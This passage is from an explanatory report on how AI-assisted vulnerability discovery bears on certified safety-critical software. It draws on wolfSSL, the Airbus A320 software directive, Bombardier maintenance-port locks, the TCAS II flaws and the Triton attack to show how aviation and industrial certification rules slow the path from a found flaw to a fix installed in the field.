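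wolfSSL's experience suggests that thorough checking can still leave flaws for AI tools to find. Before Mythos Preview examined the library, the company had used static analysis, which looks for mistakes without running the program, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. It had also used expert reviews, compliance audits and its own AI tools. DO-178C requires traceability and structural coverage, but these help much less when the code lacks a protection that nobody thought to require.

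An independent laboratory could test this directly by running the same AI tool, with the same budget, on the ordinary library and on the certified versions. It could publish the number of confirmed flaws per thousand lines without describing the flaws. If the certified code had far fewer, that would be good evidence that process assurance also keeps out security flaws. The laboratory would have to compare the same functions in each version, because the aviation kit contains only part of the library.

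### Other possible cases

Anthropic's dashboard also includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source library for exchanging data between industrial machines. The entry covers only the library, so a manufacturer that uses it in a certified controller would have to find out whether the flaw affects that controller.

In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written tools against Siemens S7 industrial controllers. The controllers they listed include the F-series, which companies use for safety functions (Drives & Controls, 2026). The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet and got in through weak or default login settings. AI tools made the attacks easier to carry out, but nothing in the warning indicates that the tools found new flaws in certified safety software.

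ITPro's *An evolution in threat actor capabilities* quotes CISA's warning that controllers exposed to the internet are "at high risk for exploitation". The agencies advised operators to install security updates and, where possible, keep the controllers off the internet. SecurityWeek reports attacks in at least 12 US states on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It knew of no confirmed disruption to water supplies.

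The aviation security company CYVIATION announced that it had discovered a vulnerability in PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. The flaw, CVE-2026-1579, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Someone on the drone's network could take control of its flight path if the operator had kept the default settings. Operators can prevent this by turning on a protection that PX4 includes.

The PX4 problem is weak evidence about certified software. PX4 has no certificate, the company's announcement does not mention any use of AI, and the problem was a default setting that certifiers might well have questioned.

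| Case | Did AI find the flaw? | Was a certified version affected? | Could an attacker reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL's ordinary library | Yes | No, this version is uncertified | Yes, over a network |
| wolfSSL's security-validated version | Yes | Yes, for some customers | Depends on the customer's application |
| wolfSSL's DO-178C kit | Yes, in the related library | Probably not, but unconfirmed | Unknown |
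| open62541 | Yes | Unknown | Depends on the product |
| Siemens controllers | No, but attackers used AI-written tools | The warning covers safety controllers | Yes, if exposed with weak login settings |
| PX4 | No AI role reported | No, PX4 is uncertified | Yes, from the drone's network |

None of these is a confirmed case of an AI tool finding a usable flaw in software with a safety certificate. Human researchers have found flaws in certified equipment, such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems and the Boeing 737's avionics, so certification doesn't rule them out.

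### Why the public record is thin

The lack of public cases could mean that certified software has fewer flaws, but it could also be because the software is hard to obtain and examine. The source code of avionics and industrial controllers is usually secret. AI tools can examine a compiled program without its source code, but that is generally harder, and a researcher first has to obtain the program.

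The researcher may also need the equipment, because many flaws appear only when the software runs on its intended hardware and receives realistic signals. Few people can buy a flight computer and the instruments that feed it data, whereas anyone can download PHP and test it on a laptop.

The companies with the best tools have mostly searched software other than certified safety-critical systems. Project Glasswing's launch partners were technology and security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, none of which specialises in avionics or plant controllers. Lavender, the chief technology officer of Dragos, writes in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that most AI vulnerability discovery has been developed and tested on ordinary IT systems. Dragos, which makes software that monitors industrial networks, has begun searching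 its own products with Mythos Preview and plans to share what it learns, but this will not directly reveal how many flaws the controllers it monitors have.

Disclosure is often confidential. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own certified product may tell the authority and its customers without publishing anything, particularly if the fix will take a year to reach those customers. Flaws in the certified products with the slowest updates may therefore be the last to appear in public counts.

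There is no public figure for how often AI tools find flaws in certified software. Their results on ordinary software make it likely that they will find some, because human engineers write both kinds of code and the two often share components. It is still unknown how many flaws they will find and how many of those an attacker could use.

### From disclosure to exploitation

Mayoral-Vilches cites a dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits, combined from ten sources. The median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share that attackers could exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

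These figures cover only vulnerabilities that have exploits, and most vulnerabilities never get one, so the figures don't mean that attackers exploit half of all new flaws on the first day. VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws out of 442 better indicates how rare exploitation is, although many of the 442 are recent and attackers may yet exploit more of them.

The recent medians are also too low, because slow exploits have not had time to appear. Suppose 1,000 flaws become public in the same week, and attackers exploit ten immediately and another 15 two years later. A researcher who checks after one year will see ten exploits and report a median of zero days, while one who checks after three years will see 25 and report a median of two years. In both cases, at least 975 of the flaws remain unexploited.

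Slow exploits for 2018 and 2021 have had much longer to appear, so this bias affects the fall between those years less, and the acceleration is probably real.

Even a much less extreme trend would be a problem for certified equipment. If attackers exploit a reachable flaw within 68 days and a fix takes a year, the operator must rely on compensating controls for most of that year. A median of zero days would mean that the operator often needs those controls before the flaw is public. Faster recertification would help little in the first few days, because no approval process is likely to be that quick.

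Basic protections can cover part of that period. In the Siemens attacks that Drives & Controls describes, AI helped the attackers develop tools faster, but they still relied on exposed or poorly separated controllers with weak login settings. Isolating the controllers and strengthening their logins would probably have stopped many of the attacks.

This supports the defenders of certification, who emphasise barriers rather than flawless code. But the US agencies also advised operators to install security updates, according to ITPro, which is the hardest part for operators of certified equipment. The warning covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and it concerns industrial controllers, not aircraft, so it gives little idea of what a skilled attacker could do with a new flaw in a flight computer.

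### Little's law and the number of open flaws

Even without a measured rate of discovery, it is possible to work out what a given rate would mean. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the average number of items waiting to how fast they arrive and how long each one waits. Applied to known flaws, it becomes:

open flaws = discovery rate × exposure time

Suppose the average exposure time for a certified product is 18 months. If people find four flaws a year, an average of 4 × 1.5 = 6 are open at any time. If AI tools raise the rate to 40 a year, the average rises to 60. To get back to six, the manufacturer and operators would have to cut the exposure time to about 55 days.

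One release can fix many flaws, so ten times as many flaws do not require ten times as many recertifications. wolfSSL (2026) reports that version 5.9.1 fixed 22 CVEs, more than the company had filed in an entire previous year. Suppose a manufacturer of certified equipment begins one release a year, which needs one approval whether it contains four fixes or 40. If each release takes 12 months to test, approve and install, a fix takes 18 months on average to reach every device, because the next release begins an average of six months after the flaw is found.

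Combining corrections therefore keeps the approval work manageable, but it does not reduce the number of open flaws, which is still 60 because each flaw stays open for 18 months on average. A release with 40 corrections is also harder to test than one with four. If the extra testing takes another six months, the average number of open flaws rises to 80.

Most of the 60 flaws may be harmless. If an attacker could reach and dangerously exploit one in 20, three dangerous flaws would be open on average, compared with 0.3 at the old discovery rate. That share depends heavily on the barriers around the equipment. If better separation reduced it to one in 200, the average would return to 0.3 without faster updates.

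Little's law also assumes a steady rate, but AI discovery may come in a burst. wolfSSL reports that discoveries in its own code are beginning to slow, partly because the tools have already found the easy flaws. If a new tool found 60 flaws in a certified product in one week and none afterwards, the number of open flaws would fall to zero once every operator had installed the fixes. A manufacturer could avoid much of such a burst by using the best available tools before seeking approval, but it would face another if a later model could find flaws that earlier ones had missed.

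## How quickly certified aircraft software can be changed

An aircraft stays exposed to a software flaw while somebody judges how serious it is, engineers produce an approved remedy, and airlines install it across the fleet. Recertification is part of the second step and may not cause most of the delay. There seem to be no published averages for how long any of the three steps takes, so the best public evidence comes from the rules and a few individual cases.

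### From a report to the fleet

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that lets an attacker blank a cockpit display running Level B software. The manufacturer's engineers confirm the flaw and begin a safety assessment to determine what information the crew would lose, whether a second display would keep working, and whether an attacker could reach the flaw on an aircraft in service. If the manufacturer concludes that the condition may be unsafe, it must tell EASA within 72 hours under EU rules.

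Programmers then write a correction, and engineers carry out a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and which evidence they must produce again. They use the traces that DO-178C requires between code, requirements and tests. For example, the traces might connect a 12-line correction to three requirements and 40 tests. The new version may also need more memory or run more slowly, so the engineers have to check that the display still refreshes in time and does not disturb other programs on the same computer. A very small correction can therefore require a lot of testing. If the flaw exists because nobody had specified a protection, the engineers must also add a requirement and may have to revise the safety assessment.

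The manufacturer also classifies the change as minor or major. In both the United States and the EU, a minor change is one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. EASA's guidance treats nearly any change to the executable code of Level A or B software as major, so the display correction would be major even at 12 lines. A manufacturer that EASA has approved as a design organisation can approve its own minor changes. Major changes usually go to EASA, although it lets some experienced organisations approve certain kinds themselves. The classification depends on what the change could do to the aircraft, so urgency alone does not make a security correction minor.

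To verify the change, engineers then repeat the affected reviews and tests, measure structural coverage again, and arrange independent checks where the software's assurance level requires them. For flight controls, they may also need to test the software in flight or on a laboratory rig with real aircraft parts. The aviation authority or its representatives then examine the evidence and approve the new version. Authorities in other countries must accept it too, though agreements between them avoid much of the duplicate work.

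The manufacturer sends airlines a service bulletin with instructions for installing the new version. Technicians can load software onto some computers without removing them from the aircraft, but have to swap others for a different unit. Airlines can usually decide whether to follow a service bulletin, but they must comply with an airworthiness directive. The authority normally publishes a draft directive for comment, but skips this step if the danger is too urgent.

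A regulator can issue a directive before new software is ready. In 2015, the FAA learned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power if its generators' control computers ran continuously for 248 days. It ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until Boeing had corrected the software. This legally binding compensating control worked because the failure depended on how long the computers had been running. A similar measure is harder to find against an attacker who can choose when to act.

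### The aircraft security standards

Engineers who fix a vulnerability must also check that the aircraft still meets its security requirements. RTCA and EUROCAE jointly publish the three main standards for this.

| Standard | European name | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DO-326A | ED-202A | The security process that an applicant follows during certification |
| DO-356A | ED-203A | Methods for assessing risks and testing protections |
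| DO-355A | ED-204A | Keeping the aircraft secure after delivery |

Under DO-326A, the applicant identifies which systems need protection and where an attacker could get in, works out how an attack could affect safety, and shows that the protections reduce each risk to an acceptable level. DO-356A provides methods for rating threats and deciding how much evidence each protection needs. It includes a step called refutation, in which testers try to defeat the protections instead of confirming that they work as specified. AI vulnerability discovery suits this step. DO-355A covers aircraft in service, including how airlines handle software, digital keys, maintenance laptops and security incidents.

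In Europe, the underlying legal requirement for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1319, which EASA adopted in July 2020. Applicants must identify, assess and reduce the safety risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" with the aircraft's systems, and provide instructions for maintaining the protections. The term covers malicious software but not radio jamming or physical attacks such as cutting wires. The rule also excludes theft of credit card numbers from the passenger payment system, unless the same route could be used to reach a system that matters for safety.

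CS 25.1319 applies to new designs and to substantial redesigns of old ones. It sets no deadline for correcting vulnerabilities found later, so the speed of a correction depends on the general rules for changes and unsafe conditions. Those rules are the same for security flaws as for mechanical defects such as a cracked bracket.

### Special conditions and the FAA's proposed rule

The FAA has no equivalent general rule yet, but it proposed one in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The proposal describes the existing airworthiness rules as "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities that come with more connected aircraft. The FAA has therefore written cybersecurity special conditions for every new large aeroplane since the Boeing 787, and for relevant design changes.

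These conditions generally require three things of the applicant:

- isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, or protect them against it
- prevent accidental or malicious changes to systems that the aircraft needs for safe operation
- establish procedures to keep the protections working in service

In June 2026, the FAA (2026) issued special conditions for the Boeing 757-200, a design from the early 1980s, because Honeywell is modifying the aircraft with a digital architecture that allows more connections. This supports the defenders' argument that a new connection lets the authority demand protections. However, improvements in attackers' tools alone would not have led the FAA to issue new conditions for an unmodified 757.

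The FAA issued 68 sets of these special conditions between 2013 and 2022, and estimates that each took about 170 hours of its staff's time, or about 1,160 hours a year in total. The proposed rule would make most of them unnecessary by applying broadly the same requirements to all large aeroplanes and to engines and propellers. It would also bring the FAA's standards into line with EASA's. The FAA expects to save only about $92,000 a year, and had too little information to estimate the savings for manufacturers. The rule might shorten the approval of new designs, but a correction that adds no new connection would probably not need special conditions even under the current rules.

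The proposal has also moved slowly. A working group of government and industry experts recommended such a rule in August 2016. EASA, which took part, adopted the group's wording less than four years later, but the FAA did not publish its own version until August 2024. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) states that the industry expected the final rule in the second half of 2026. As of 1 June, the FAA had not sent it to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026).

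*Executive Order Review Search Results*, the White House's list of 173 rules under review in late October, still did not include the rule. This is only weak evidence of further delay, because the FAA classed its proposal as not "significant", such rules do not normally need White House review, and the list omits rules whose review is over. But the FAA does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so it still uses special conditions.

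### The Airbus A320 flight control computer

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the crew and briefly lost altitude. Airbus traced the event to a possible malfunction of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to EASA, a software update had made the computer susceptible to the problem. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. The failure was accidental, but the fix had to go through the same approval system as a security fix.

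On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus told operators to replace the affected software version, L104, and EASA issued an emergency directive. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight after 29 November, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

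The FAA issued a matching emergency directive on the same day and invited comments only afterwards. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours' work per aircraft, or $255 in labour. The directive covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work.

ch-aviation (2025) reported that the problem affected around 6,000 aircraft worldwide. Technicians could reload the earlier software on newer aircraft in a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed a hardware change. By the next morning, IndiGo had fixed nearly all of its about 200 affected aircraft, and Wizz Air had fixed its whole fleet. The Colombian airline Avianca expected ten days of disruption and stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

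Part of the early difficulty was identifying which aircraft had the faulty version. American Airlines first counted about 340, then 209 after Airbus clarified its instructions. Airbus revised those instructions twice within two days. An airline that does not know exactly which software each aircraft runs will lose time at this stage, even if technicians can load the replacement quickly.

The work was quick mainly because the airlines went back to an earlier approved version, L103+, so Airbus did not have to write a fix, repeat the tests or have a new version certified before the aircraft could fly again. The case is good evidence that airlines can change certified software on hundreds of aircraft overnight, but it doesn't show how long recertification takes.

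EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced the emergency order and also allows "any subsequent" version that Airbus's instructions make eligible, except the faulty one. EASA explains that it had determined that versions other than L103+ could be acceptable. The directive does not name a newer version or give an approval date for one, and no other public document seems to give that date.

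The two directives are 222 days apart, a little over seven months, but that doesn't measure how long recertification takes. EASA had put a draft out for consultation in April, so a newer software version may have been ready well before July. The wording may also just leave room for a version Airbus had not yet finished.

### Locks for Bombardier business jets

Bombardier's Global 5000, 5500, 6000 and 6500 business jets had poorly secured maintenance ports, so someone might have been able to connect to the aircraft's networks without permission. Bombardier published service bulletins on 20 July 2022 with instructions for fitting locks to fix the problem.

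Canada, where Bombardier is based, made the work compulsory two and a half years later. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025), issued on 15 January 2025, gave owners six months from 29 January to complete it. The FAA sent its own directive to known American owners in July 2025 and published it on 17 February 2026. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), the directive covers 1,313 US-registered aircraft, and fitting the locks takes one hour and costs $887, including parts.

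The American rule also allowed six months, which gave owners whom the FAA had not reached directly until 4 September 2026. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) gives the same date. The last deadline for an hour's work fell more than four years after Bombardier published the instructions.

The most likely explanation for this delay is that the authorities did not consider the danger urgent. An intruder would first have had to reach the aircraft, and business jets usually stand in areas with some security. Software recertification cannot explain the delay, because nobody changed any software. A problem with the instructions cannot explain much of it either. Bombardier revised the bulletins for two of the four models in August 2024, but Transport Canada also accepted locks that owners had fitted under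 the 2022 versions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether this judgement was sound, because neither authority has explained what an intruder could have done with the unapproved access to the network interfaces that the directives mention. The FAA's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its deadline. It wrote that the condition "must be immediately addressed" and that inviting comments before owners had complied would be "detrimental to transportation security", yet it gave them half a year. This makes more sense if the FAA's main worry was publicity, since writing to owners first gave them time to fit the locks before most people heard about the ports.

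Some owners probably fitted the locks in 2022, since a bulletin allows them to act without waiting for an order. The FAA's figure of 1,313 is the number of aircraft the rule covers, and the agency did not estimate how many still had unlocked ports. The average exposure could therefore have been much shorter than four years.

The seven months between the FAA's letter to owners and its public rule also affect how much outsiders can learn about vulnerabilities in certified equipment. During that time, an American aircraft type was under a binding order to correct a security weakness, but the order was not in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. Canada's directive was already public, but a similar American case without a foreign directive could have stayed out of public view for longer.

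### The TCAS II collision-avoidance system

TCAS II, which airliners around the world carry, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. On 21 January 2025, CISA (2025) released an advisory about two vulnerabilities reported by researchers at the University of Genoa and two other European institutions. An attacker could use one to make nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilots' display and trigger unnecessary instructions to climb or descend. The other could stop the system from giving any instructions to climb or descend.

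According to CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, airlines can remove the second flaw only by moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, or by upgrading the transponder (the radio unit that answers signals from other aircraft and the ground) to a more recent standard. CISA listed no mitigation for the flaw that creates false aircraft, and the record at OpenCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, still lists none. Nobody is known to have exploited this flaw.

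The weakness is in the TCAS II standard itself, so every manufacturer that implements the standard correctly will deliver the same flaw, even if its product satisfies every objective of DO-178C. No company can correct it alone, because collision avoidance works only if aircraft from different makers and countries use compatible signals. The industry would have to agree on a new standard, build and certify equipment that meets it, and run old and new equipment side by side for years.

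Pilots' text messages present a similar difficulty. GAO said they can be forged partly because of the design of the protocol, the shared rules for exchanging them. An airline that added a way to verify senders would gain little until air traffic control used it too.

CISA judged that exploiting either TCAS II flaw needed "very specific conditions" and that attackers were unlikely to do so outside a laboratory. The FAA took part in the discussions behind CISA's advisory. If that judgment is right, leaving the system in service is reasonable, particularly because TCAS II prevents collisions and would be dangerous to switch off.

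CISA described attacks on both flaws as highly complex, but its severity ratings assume high complexity for only one of them. It assumed low complexity for the flaw that silences the system, which NVD's *CVE-2024-11166 Detail* (2025) records as 7.1 out of 10. The flaw without a mitigation scores lower, at 6 out of 10, because CISA assumed high complexity. If CISA's judgement depends mostly on the skill an attack requires, it should be repeated as AI tools improve, but it will last longer if it depends mostly on the physical conditions.

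### What sets the pace

None of these three problems is known to have been discovered by AI. The A320 problem appeared in flight, human researchers reported the TCAS II flaws, and neither aviation authority has said who noticed Bombardier's ports. The cases help show how the system responds once a problem is known, but three well-documented cases are not a representative sample.

| | A320 | Bombardier jets | TCAS II |
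|---|---|---|---|
| Where the problem lies | A recent software version | Unlocked ports | A shared standard and, for one flaw, older transponders |
| Remedy | Earlier approved version | Locks | New equipment for one flaw, none listed for the other |
| When the remedy existed | Before the event | July 2022 | For one flaw, by the time of disclosure |
| Work per aircraft | About 3 hours | About 1 hour | No published estimate |
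| First binding order | November 2025 | January 2025 | None in CISA's advisory |
| Time allowed | Before the next flight | Six months | No deadline |

The A320 fix was treated as more urgent than the Bombardier fix mainly because the authorities judged the problem more severe. Both fixes took technicians only a few hours per aircraft and already existed when the authorities ordered them. A320 operators had about a day to begin, while Bombardier's bulletins stayed voluntary for two and a half years. An A320 had already malfunctioned with passengers on board, whereas nobody had publicly reported an attack through the Bombardier ports.

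Most of the flaws that AI tools report will resemble the Bombardier ports more than the A320. No in-flight incident will have shown the danger, so officials will have to estimate what an attacker could do. If ten times as many reports arrive, they may queue for this assessment before anyone starts writing a fix. A manufacturer could shorten the queue by demonstrating on a test rig what a flaw does.

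The A320's operators did not have to wait for new software because they could revert to an earlier approved version. Reverting would help against a vulnerability only if a recent update had introduced it. AI tools often find old flaws, like the two that had been in PHP for more than a decade, and a flaw that old is probably in every earlier version as well. Reverting also removes the newer version's improvements. If the update had fixed another vulnerability, the airline would be reintroducing one that attackers may already know about.

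The hardest case for the present system would therefore be a severe, reachable vulnerability that has been in the code since the aircraft entered service. The authority could issue a directive within a day, but at first it could only order a compensating control or ground the aircraft. Engineers would have to write new software, and it would have to go through change impact analysis, verification and approval before airlines could install it. None of the three cases followed that sequence.

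The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020, after approving new flight control software. The original software had a dangerous specification; it had not been attacked. Those twenty months also covered accident investigations, changes to pilot training and exceptional public scrutiny, so an ordinary correction should take far less time. But the grounding kept passengers off the aircraft while engineers worked on the software. If a vulnerability seemed less urgent, the FAA would probably let the aircraft keep flying, and it would remain exposed during recertification.

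## How quickly industrial control equipment can be changed

The owner of a chemical plant usually decides when to install new software on the plant's safety controllers, whereas an aviation authority can order every owner of an aircraft type to fix it by a set date. The controller software also passes through more companies before reaching the plant than aircraft software does before reaching the aircraft. The rules for approving a change resemble those for aircraft, but if a plant runs day and night, it may take longer to get a chance to install the new version than to get it approved.

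### Changing safety software under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires manufacturers to follow a planned procedure when they change software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) describes the evidence assessors should look for. Someone must record a request that gives the reason for the change and the hazards it may affect, and an authorised person must approve it. Engineers then carry out a change impact analysis. If the change affects safety, they return to the development stage it affects, such as requirements or design, and redo the work from there. They test the changed modules and any others affected, then revalidate the complete system.

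The assessor should be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1, someone who did not take part in the work is enough. At SIL 3 the standard recommends a separate department or organisation, and at SIL 4 a separate organisation. The guide's clauses on modification contain no deadline and no faster route for urgent security fixes.

A security fix reopens the safety approval when it changes something the approval depends on. Suppose a controller has a flaw in the web page that technicians use to read its status. If the impact analysis shows that the page cannot disturb the shutdown function, engineers may need to retest very little. If the page and the shutdown function share memory or processor time, engineers have to retest the shutdown function even though its code has not changed.

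Patching ready-made safety software can also require a new assessment. CODESYS sells safety software that other companies build into their controllers. It lists the component versions in its SIL 2 release and notes that the assessment covered only this combination (CODESYS, 2025). The equipment maker or end user must assess any deviation, including the replacement of a vulnerable component with a patched version.

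### Malicious acts in IEC 61508

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a review of two safety standards, collects the few clauses of IEC 61508 that mention security. Engineers must identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they consider an attack reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threat, and if they find threats, they should analyse vulnerabilities. Only identifying hazards is compulsory, because such standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. IEC 61508 refers engineers to IEC 62443 for guidance.

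IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is stricter than IEC 61508. It requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified. The plant's owner, who usually knows best what the equipment is connected to, may be responsible for this. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that neither standard would eliminate the weaknesses investigators recorded at nuclear power plants, such as undocumented internet connections and unchanged factory passwords. The review does not demonstrate this in detail, leaving that "to the reader as an exercise", but the clauses it quotes do lack specific protections.

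The words "reasonably foreseeable" let IEC 61508 adapt to some extent. As AI tools make attacks easier, engineers will find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. But the quoted clauses set no date for repeating an old analysis. *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, an engineer's message to a system-safety mailing list, proposed about 15 pages of amendments, including a requirement to evaluate whether software keeps its safety rating despite its vulnerabilities. For machinery, the IEC published a specification on deliberate attacks in 2023, but it does not cover the design of the devices, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2023).

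### IEC 62443 and its certificates

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for manufacturers, integrators and plant owners. Three of these parts deal most directly with updates.

| Part | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | Secure development | A process for designing, testing and updating products, including a policy on how quickly to deliver security fixes |
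| 4-2 | Components | Technical protections in the product, such as user authentication, graded by security level |
| 2-3 | Patch management | Guidance on how suppliers and plant owners test patches, share information about them and track them |

Under part 4-1, the manufacturer sets its own delivery times. The security levels in part 4-2 run from level 1, which concerns casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, which concerns skilled attackers with extensive resources.

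TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/CSA 1000.01/23* (2023) rates the Tricon CX, a safety controller from the French company Schneider Electric, at security level 1. TÜV Rheinland is a German testing company that also certifies safety. The level describes only the protections built into the component, and a plant is supposed to add its own. Even so, level 1 is a modest rating for a product whose predecessor was the target of one of the best-known attacks on industrial equipment.

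The certificate is valid only for products identical to the one tested. By September 2025 its appendix listed seven versions, including small updates such as 12.1.1 and 12.1.2, and cited nine dated assessment reports from the previous 22 months, or about one every twelve weeks. An assessor can evidently keep up with steady updates, although the appendix does not show how long each assessment took or which updates fixed vulnerabilities.

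The product certificate also lapses if the product is no longer covered by the manufacturer's certified development process. That process has its own certificate, ISASecure's *Certificate No. 968/SDLA 107.05/26*. The vehicle rules have a similar pair of approvals.

Safety certificates can also depend on a list of versions. TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* (2022) for AADvance, a controller made by Rockwell Automation, ties the certificate to named software revisions and the reports on them. If a controller has both kinds of certificate, a manufacturer that fixes a security flaw in it may therefore need to add the new version to two lists.

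### From the maker to the plant

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a chemical reactor's SIL 3 shutdown controller. The maker corrects the code, analyses the impact and repeats the tests, and an independent assessor reviews the evidence. These steps take nine months in total, as in the earlier controller example.

The new version then goes to a system integrator, the company that built this plant's safety system out of the maker's controllers. The integrator has to check that the plant's own program, which specifies when to close which valve, still behaves correctly on the new version. The owner also reviews the change and looks for a time to install it. Installing it may leave a running reactor unprotected, so the owner may wait for the next maintenance shutdown.

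Large continuous plants can run for years between major shutdowns. If a plant shuts down every four years and a fix is ready at a random point in that cycle, the average wait to install it is two years. If correction and reapproval take nine months, the average exposure time is 9 + 24 = 33 months. Halving the time for correction and reapproval would reduce this to 28.5 months, a reduction of only 14%.

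Some updates can be installed sooner, because some controllers have redundant modules that technicians can replace one at a time and some plants stop more often. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM (V1.1)* (2021) describes how to fix six low-severity flaws that could make part of a Tricon controller restart. Owners had to call the company and schedule maintenance. Its engineers supplied the corrected software, which had to be installed on each affected module before the module returned to the system. Schneider strongly recommended testing the update on offline equipment first, and listed protections for owners who chose not to install it. The notice does not specify whether the plant had to stop.

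### The Triton attack

On 4 August 2017, a petrochemical customer called Schneider to report a problem with a safety system, according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Attackers had put malware, later named Triton, on Tricon controllers at a plant in Saudi Arabia. The intrusion was discovered because it caused a shutdown, SecurityWeek reported.

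The controllers were there to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. The FBI warned that if they had failed to do so, Triton could have led to damage and even deaths. Other equipment runs the process, so disabling a safety system does not cause an accident by itself. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *AL17-015* cites a US government analysis that Triton could be very damaging if combined with an attack on that equipment.

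The affected versions, 10.0 to 10.4, include Tricon 10.2.1, whose safety certificate is public. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006) found it suitable for uses up to SIL 3. The attacked plant may have run a different affected version. The assessors applied standards for functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic interference, boilers and fire alarms, but none for security. They examined the development process and reviewed the analysis of how the new hardware could fail. Every fault the engineers assumed or inserted was either detected or put the system into its safe state.

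Triton contradicted none of those results. The Tricon's three parallel channels protect it well against random hardware faults, but much less against a software flaw that all three share. The SIL 3 finding could still be correct for accidents even though the controller was open to attack, and much the same is true of a Level A finding for aircraft software.

Schneider said in January 2018 that it would release a patch within weeks, according to SecurityWeek. Schneider Electric (2018) announced version 11.3 on 22 May, while the FBI dates the release to June. The fix therefore came nine and a half to eleven months after the customer's call. The new version had TÜV Rheinland certification up to SIL 3, so it went through a safety assessment, but no public document shows how much of the delay the assessment caused.

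The 2006 assessment lasted from January to October and covered changes that included two new modules, but the manufacturer was still writing specifications during that time. Its final documents are dated 27 October, and TÜV Rheinland issued its report four days later. Assessors who work alongside the developers may therefore add little delay at the end, though the developers must still produce all the evidence.

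Owners took much longer to act than the manufacturer. Schneider told Fox Business that Triton would not work on newer Tricon devices but that thousands of older ones were in use. In April 2018, before version 11.3 was announced, the official advisory reproduced in AusCERT's *ESB-2018.1187* (2018) recommended upgrading to the latest 11.x version. In March 2022, nearly four years after the corrected version came out, the FBI warned that plants were still using older, vulnerable controllers. Nobody has published how many, and some may have been well isolated. But the delay continued for years after the approval, so reapproval cannot explain it.

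### Other measured delays

Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) report in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* that earlier measurements of industrial patching showed slow and uneven progress. They attribute this to long maintenance intervals, the need for vendors' approval and the variety of equipment, but give no durations. Public cases that include dates mostly show when a manufacturer offered a fix, not when plants installed it.

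In late July 2018, a researcher reported a flaw in the Triconex emulator, a program that imitates the safety controller. SecurityWeek reported that Schneider at first considered not fixing it because the impact was low, then planned a patch for January and later postponed it to July, about a year after the flaw was reported. Low priority probably explains the delay better than recertification does, since the flaw was not in the controller itself.

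A longer delay ended in September 2026, when Schneider added patches for its Modicon MC80 controller to four older advisories. SecurityWeek reported that the advisories updated that day included one from 2019. If the MC80 was affected from the start, its owners waited about seven years for that patch. On the same day, Schneider disclosed a critical flaw in both the ordinary and safety versions of another controller, the Modicon M580. When the two versions share software, a flaw in the cheaper, more common one can also expose the certified one.

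These cases come from published advisories, and long delays attract more attention than short ones. The cases therefore show that waits of a year or more happen, but not how common they are.

### Protecting equipment that cannot be patched

Until a plant can patch a controller, it has to rely on compensating controls. It can separate the controller from other networks, allow connections only from named computers, or install a device that filters out harmful messages before they reach the controller, a method known as virtual patching. It can also keep a physical key switch in the position that blocks reprogramming.

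After Triton, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from the US government's industrial security team, recommended keeping safety systems off the internet, behind firewalls and isolated from all other networks. It also recommended keeping controllers in locked cabinets, with an alarm if anyone left the key switch in the programming position. Triton needed both access to the safety network and a switch in that position, so preventing either could have stopped it. Schneider made the same point in its defence.

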